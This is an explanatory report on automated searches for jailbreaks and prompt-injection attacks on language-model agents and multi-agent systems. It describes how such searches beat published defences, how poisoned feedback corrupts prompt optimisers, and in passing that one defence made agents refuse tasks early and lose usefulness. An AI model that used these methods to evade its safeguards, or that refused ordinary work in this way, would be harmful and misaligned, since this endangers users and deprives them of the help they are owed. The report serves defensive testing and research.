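*Persuasion from Within* (November 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker in a learned model of the debate. Reinforcement learning takes many trials, and the learned model can supply them without querying the target each time. But the model must first be trained on collected debates, and the attacker may learn to exploit the model's errors rather than the agents' weaknesses, much as a search can exploit a poor judge. The relevant result is therefore the success rate in real debates that were not used in training.

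### People against automated search

On a selected subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that a search that used a language model to write mutations succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded 100%.

A case counts as a collective success if any one participant solves it. The result therefore shows that the participants as a group found attacks the automated search missed, but not that a typical person would do better than the search. Neither figure is an estimate for the full set of tests, because the subset was selected.

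*TROPT* ranks token searches by how well they work against mid-sized open models, and it doesn't compare them with people or LLM optimisers. Its ranking therefore doesn't contradict Nasr and colleagues' view that gradient attacks on language models are unreliable.

### How much the search itself adds

GPT-4o wrote the text attacks in *HAM3* (2026). If a capable model can write effective attacks on the first attempt, an LLM optimiser's repeated feedback and revision may add less than its success rate suggests.

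Several of the results above suggest that attacks can succeed with little or no optimisation. In the tool-selection study, the LLM search usually ended after one round, before the feedback step could run. GPT-4o averaged 56.2% as MAST's attack model without training or a search over failed attempts. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested eight ways of strengthening a token search on Gemma-3-12B. The most effective was a human-written template, and they attribute most of its success to the template rather than to the optimisation that followed.

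Easy targets could explain much of this, because search is unnecessary when the first draft works. Revision can help a great deal on harder targets, as it did for *IterInject*'s prepared texts, although part of that gain could come from having more attempts.

An experimenter could separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated attempts by giving a search and a set of fresh drafts the same query budget. If each draft works 4.5% of the time, at least one of twenty independent drafts will work about 60% of the time. Comparing a search that succeeds on 60% of questions with a single draft therefore greatly overstates what the feedback contributes.

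### Access and cost

The methods also spend their resources at different times. A search pays for every new attack, while a trained attacker pays mostly in advance. If training costs T, and one attack costs s by search and a little less, a, with the trained model, training is cheaper after

T / (s − a)

attacks. MAST's preference training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, or 18 processor-hours. A GCG run in *TROPT* took about one hour on one processor against Gemma-3-12B. If a trained attack cost almost nothing to run, the two would break even after about 18 attacks. The real number is probably higher, because the 18 hours appear to leave out the tree search, which produced about 20,000 training pairs in each of three rounds and relied on GPT-4o to value the moves. The processors and targets also differed.

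Repeated queries to the target can also reveal that a search is under way. The tool-selection attack and M-Spoiler avoid this by running the search entirely on the attacker's own machines.

In the table below, success rates are comparable only between rows with the same letter. Figures marked with an asterisk are not comparable even within their group, because the attackers had different goals or numbers of attempts. Rows in group A list the MetaTool result first and the ToolBench result second.

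| Group | Method | Access to the target | Queries during the search | Computing or training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LLM search, tool selection | None | None | 12–30 local model calls on one task | 94.2%, 84.1% |
| A | Gradient search, tool selection | None, but needs a surrogate's weights | None | 400 iterations | 93.8%, 88.8% |
| B | GCG in *TROPT* | Weights | Runs on the target model | About one processor-hour | Mean rank 4.5 of 14 |
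| B | RAL in *TROPT* | Output probabilities | Runs on the target model | Same limit as GCG | Mean rank 5 of 14 |
| C | GCG against two agents | Weights of one agent | None to the whole system | Up to 500 iterations | 37.2% |
| C | M-Spoiler, two turns | Weights of one agent | None to the whole system | Up to 500 iterations, each with debates | 49.3% |
| D | Agent-in-the-Middle | Messages to one agent | None before the attack | No training | 67.2%* |
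| D | MAST | Messages on some channels | None before the attack | 18 processor-hours plus tree search | 82.9%* |
| E | Search with LLM-written mutations | Inputs and outputs | One per attempt | No training | 69%* |
| E | Human participants together | Inputs and outputs | One per attempt | People's time | 100%* |

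## Testing and defending systems against these searches

Developers and independent testers run the same searches as attackers, hoping to find weaknesses first. A working attack is clear evidence of a weakness, but a failed search is harder to interpret, because the system may be robust or the search may have been poor.

### What a failed search shows

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing time. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

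One of the 12 defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model keeps to its task. Another, Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. A benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but a search with an LLM optimiser succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, the search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

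The search also succeeds more often when the optimiser is given information about the defence. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the optimiser had no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when it had full information. This information was about the defence, not the task domain, but the difference shows how much a search can miss when its instructions leave out part of the target.

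Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust. It can only show that serious attempts to break the defence failed.

Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a system is safe when they have been repeated more times. If a search finds a certain weakness in 30% of its runs, a single search misses it 70% of the time, and three independent searches all miss it 34% of the time. It takes nine searches to bring that chance below 5%. Similarly, if a single candidate attack fails in all 50 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes), which would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

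### What a test report should include

A reader can judge a failed search only if the tester reports how it was done. At least five details matter.

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Optimiser model | A weak model may write poor candidates, as in the tool-selection attack. |
| Domain calibration | Instructions written for another kind of target can waste the budget. The report should say what the optimiser knew about the system and its defences. |
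| Query budget | Twenty queries and 1,000 queries are very different tests. Rehearsals on a surrogate belong in a separate count. |
| Judge | A judge that misses real successes makes the system look safe. The report should give its error rates on a sample checked by people. |
| Repeats | The report should give both the number of separate searches and the number of runs per candidate. |

As a control, the tester can also run the same search on the system with its defence switched off, or with a weakness planted on purpose. If the search fails there too, its failure against the real system is almost no evidence that the defence works.

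Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to try breaking their own defences by hand and to make it easy for others to test them, because human testers found attacks that the automated search missed.

### Fixed templates and optimised attacks

Many published tests would not meet this standard. In their 2026 review of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used optimisation to find the hostile text, while most of the others used handwritten templates. All five benchmarks in the review used only templates, and defence papers also tested mainly against templates. The review stops at October 2025, and some newer test environments, such as AutoDojo and MemoryDojo, optimise their attacks.

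A defence can score well on a template test by recognising familiar wording. The jump from 1% to 95% for Prompt Sandwiching shows how large the resulting error can be.

Template benchmarks can also hide how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. In most of their tasks, the user's request already determines what the agent should do, so an agent that ignores all instructions in outside text loses little performance. But a real user may ask an agent to read a project's setup file and follow it. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support tasks of this kind.

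### Improving attacks and defences in turn

A defender can also use an LLM optimiser to write the defence. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that grades student essays. A student may add text to an essay to try to get full marks from the grading model. The defence is a prompt instructing a model to check whether an essay contains such text.

AEGIS alternates between the two sides:

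1. The defence stays fixed while the optimiser revises the attacks over several steps.
2. The best attack stays fixed while the optimiser revises the defence.
3. The best defence becomes the target for the next round of attacks.

In AEGIS, the attacker and defender both use an extended version of ProTeGi, the method that introduced textual gradients. The extended version prompts the model for separate criticism on each objective and keeps past criticism so that the model doesn't repeat it.

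If s is the essay's normal grade, s′ its grade with the attack and M the maximum grade, an attack's score is

½ × (share of attacks that escape detection) + ½ × (s′ − s)/(M − s)

An attack that raises an essay's grade from 6 to 9 out of 10 gains three of the four points available, or 0.75. If it also escapes detection 80% of the time, its score is 0.775, the average of the two. A defence's score is the average of the share of attacks it detects and the share of honest essays it passes.

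The search used 50 essays written by a GPT model, 40 for training and 10 for validation. The final test used real essays from a course at National Taiwan University, 143 in which students had successfully manipulated the grade and 100 honest ones. AEGIS's figures are averages of three runs with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Honest essays passed |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, starting prompt | 8% | 99% |
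| Filter for statistically unusual text | 54% | 73% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 61% | 81% |
| Hand-written prompt | 64% | 91% |
| AEGIS, after eight rounds | 84% | 89% |

The 20-point gain over the hand-written prompt is too large to attribute to chance with 143 essays, though the two-point loss on honest essays could easily be chance. False alarms would still be a problem where cheating is rare. If 10 of 1,000 essays contain an attack, this defence would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag about 109 honest students.

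The main risk with this kind of training is that each side learns to beat only the other. When Liu and colleagues trained one side against a fixed opponent, that side quickly overfitted, and the defence failed to generalise to new attacks. Alternating which side is trained reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the defence still trains only against attacks that one optimiser generates.

The student essays are a good check on this because people wrote those attacks outside the search. But they are a fixed set from one course, and the students had no chance to respond to the new defence. Nasr and colleagues would call this a static test. A new search against the finished prompt would be more informative.

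The defence was also specific to the model it was trained on. With the same final prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 98% of attacks but GPT-4.1-nano detected only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected 21% with a borrowed prompt from the fourth round, and 89% with a prompt that AEGIS developed on Flash-Lite itself over four rounds. Part of this gap arose because the second prompt was stricter. It flagged 19% of honest essays, while the borrowed prompt flagged none.

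### Making the search harder

Some defences target the search instead of the finished attack. An operator can limit queries, reveal less in each reply, or look for accounts that send many similar inputs. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues re-tested limits queries or looks for repeated attempts, so the case for these two measures rests mostly on how the searches work.

If each candidate has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 90 queries has an 84% chance of at least one success. Limiting each account to 20 queries lowers the chance to 33%, but an attacker with five accounts gets 100 queries and an 87% chance. A query limit also does nothing against an attacker who develops the attack on a surrogate, as in the tool-selection attack and PIPEPOISON.

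The quiz panel could reveal less by returning only a letter, with no explanation. The optimiser would then get little feedback until a candidate succeeded, but honest users would lose the explanation too. The benefit is uncertain, since AutoDojo gained little from seeing a defence's internal scores and warnings.

An operator could detect repeated attempts by comparing the meanings of recent inputs from each account. This should work best against searches that keep revising one text, and less well against methods such as PAIR that make many fresh starts. An LLM optimiser can easily reword a candidate, so it may be better to look for a repeated aim, such as a series of inputs that all argue for Venus. Either check could also flag honest users, who sometimes rephrase questions when they dislike the answer.

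An operator can also return misleading feedback. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that plain refusals help an attacker, because the optimiser learns from each one. Their defence, ProAct, works in three steps:

1. A model checks whether the target has refused a request.
2. If so, a second model writes a harmless decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak.
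3. A third model judges the decoy, and the second revises it until the judge takes it for a real success or the budget runs out.

If ProAct's decoy fools the attacker's judge, the search stops early. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 57% to 3% and TAP's from 59% to 2%. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that spreads over a whole conversation, fell only from 100% to 52%. On another benchmark, X-Teaming still succeeded 78% of the time, down from 97%.

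The tests used the attacks' original settings, without adapting them to ProAct. An attacker who knew about ProAct could continue after the first apparent success or check the results with a better judge. Decoys are also useless when the attacker can verify whether the goal was met. For example, if the quiz panel answered "Venus" as a decoy, it would give the wrong answer the attacker wanted. When the target wrongly refuses an honest request, the user gets a decoy instead of a refusal.

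### Limiting what a bad message can do

Other defences limit the harm a successful attack can cause. With permissions, the developer or user lists what each agent may do. If the quiz panel's researcher can search the web but can't send email, no planted page can make it send an email.

A system can record where each piece of text came from and block sensitive actions that depend on untrusted text, even after several agents have passed it along. Agents can also sign their messages cryptographically, which should expose the tampering that Agent-in-the-Middle relies on. A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. If the researcher agent repeats a false claim from a web page, the checker still receives it with a valid signature.

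Separating agents' roles keeps untrusted text away from important decisions. One agent might plan the work using only the user's request, while another reads web pages but can't change the plan.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection with GPT-4o mini, on tasks where the agent had to act on what it read. MELON and Progent, which enforces permission rules, stopped almost all attacks that called an unauthorised tool. Neither helped much when the attack changed an account number in a permitted payment or supplied a false fact that led to the wrong decision. An answer of "Venus" is similar, since the spokesperson has permission to answer.

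The next table gives the running costs of four of these defences, where 100% is the cost without a defence.

| Defence | Method | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Checks each action against the user's task | 311% | 178% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time | 192% | 213% |
| Progent | Enforces permission rules | 79% | 104% |
| Delimiters | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 94% | 97% |

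Progent saved time mainly by refusing tasks early, and its utility score, which measures how well the agent does its ordinary work, fell below 0.3. Delimiters barely affected utility but gave almost no protection. Higher overhead does not guarantee security either, since MELON failed 95% of the time against an informed search.

### Choosing between redundant agents

A system can also give the same subtask to several agents and compare their answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies systems in which a manager sends each subtask to a group of ten agents and combines their responses. The attacker controls two agents in one group.

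The ReMA attack is a full LLM search. One model writes sets of malicious responses, a surrogate manager combines them with honest ones, and a critic scores the result and suggests changes. The search keeps the two best sets, writes four variations of each, and continues for 15 rounds. It produces 116 candidate sets in total without querying the target.

The SecMAS defence selects the response that agrees most with the others. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how close the responses are in meaning (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). With m agents, of which at most f are malicious, each response's score is the sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 responses most similar to it. The manager uses the response with the highest score.

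With m = 10 and f = 2, each response has six neighbours. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between two honest responses, 0.99 between the two malicious ones, and 0.5 between a malicious response and an honest one. An honest response scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A malicious response has only one malicious neighbour, so it scores 0.99 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.49 and loses.

ReMA's success rate against SecMAS never exceeded 2%, even when the optimiser had access to the combining rule. Its success rate reached 100% against some other ways of combining responses. When a manager summarised all ten responses, ReMA caused wrong answers on 61% of news tasks, even when the attacker didn't know the honest responses, the combining rule or the manager's model.

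SecMAS caused no significant loss of utility, scoring 0.88 to 0.90 across five subject areas, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the other rules. This score measures similarity to the correct answer and is rather coarse, since ordinary answers scored about 0.65 on the same scale for similarity to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The score also doesn't account for running ten agents where one might do.

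Wang and colleagues prove that the selected response stays close to the correct one if the honest responses do, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With m = 10 and f = 2, if every honest response has a similarity above 0.95 to the correct one, the proof guarantees only about 0.49 for the selected response. High similarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because replacing "Mercury" with "Venus" may barely change a sentence's embedding. In the experiments, the attacker's chosen answers differed substantially from the correct ones, which probably made them easier to reject.

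SecMAS also needs a high enough estimate of f, the number of malicious agents. It became vulnerable when f was set to 1 but two agents were malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest setting f to m/2 − 1 for a group of m agents, or 4 in a group of ten, which hardly affected utility. The honest agents must form a majority, and their errors should be independent. If all ten read the same planted page, they may agree on its false claim without the attacker controlling any of them.

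### Misleading the optimiser

The optimiser can also be vulnerable to attack. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested optimisers that use scored replies to improve an assistant's system prompt. They fed the optimiser harmful queries, interfered with the scores, or added fake scores to the text of the queries. Most of their experiments used TextGrad with GPT-4.1 and ran for 50 steps.

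The table shows how far the share of harmful replies rose above its starting value of 7% or 8%, measured with the worst prompt from any step.

| Manipulation | Intended score | Largest rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful queries | A second reward model | 16 |
| Harmful queries | Correctness | 18 |
| Real score replaced by a harmfulness score | Helpfulness | 48 |
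| Fake scores in the queries | Helpfulness | 23 |
| Fake scores, with query boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 7 |

Manipulated feedback did more damage than manipulated queries, even though false labels had done little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiments. The size of the gap depends on the score. The helpfulness model apparently also scored safe behaviour higher, which protected the prompt from harmful queries, while the other two scores gave less protection. Taking the worst of 50 prompts exaggerates small rises, so the 7 points in the last row may be partly chance.

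Defenders might be able to exploit this weakness in an attacker's optimiser, because they control the target's replies, which are part of the attacker's feedback. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues did not test optimisers that write attacks. For example, the quiz panel could express doubt at random, so that the attacker's judge gave good scores to attacks that don't work and the search wasted queries on them. ProAct's decoys already use false success in a similar way.

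The effect would probably be smaller than the 48-point rise suggests. That result required control of the score itself, which a defender normally lacks because attackers run their own judge. A defender can only put misleading text in front of the judge or optimiser, which is closer to the fake scores in the queries. The attacker can mark the boundaries of that text, as a defender would. An attacker who needs one particular letter can also use a fixed rule that ignores everything else. Random doubt would make the panel less useful to honest users, so this idea seems best suited to accounts the operator already suspects.

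The risk to defenders' own optimisers is better established. A company that improves its prompts using customer conversations lets outsiders write part of the optimiser's input. Harmful replies rose by up to 10 points even when only 10% of the queries came from the harmful set with fake scores attached. Marking the boundaries of each query is an easy precaution. Zhao and colleagues also suggest scoring replies with several independent metrics and investigating large disagreements, but leave that for future work.
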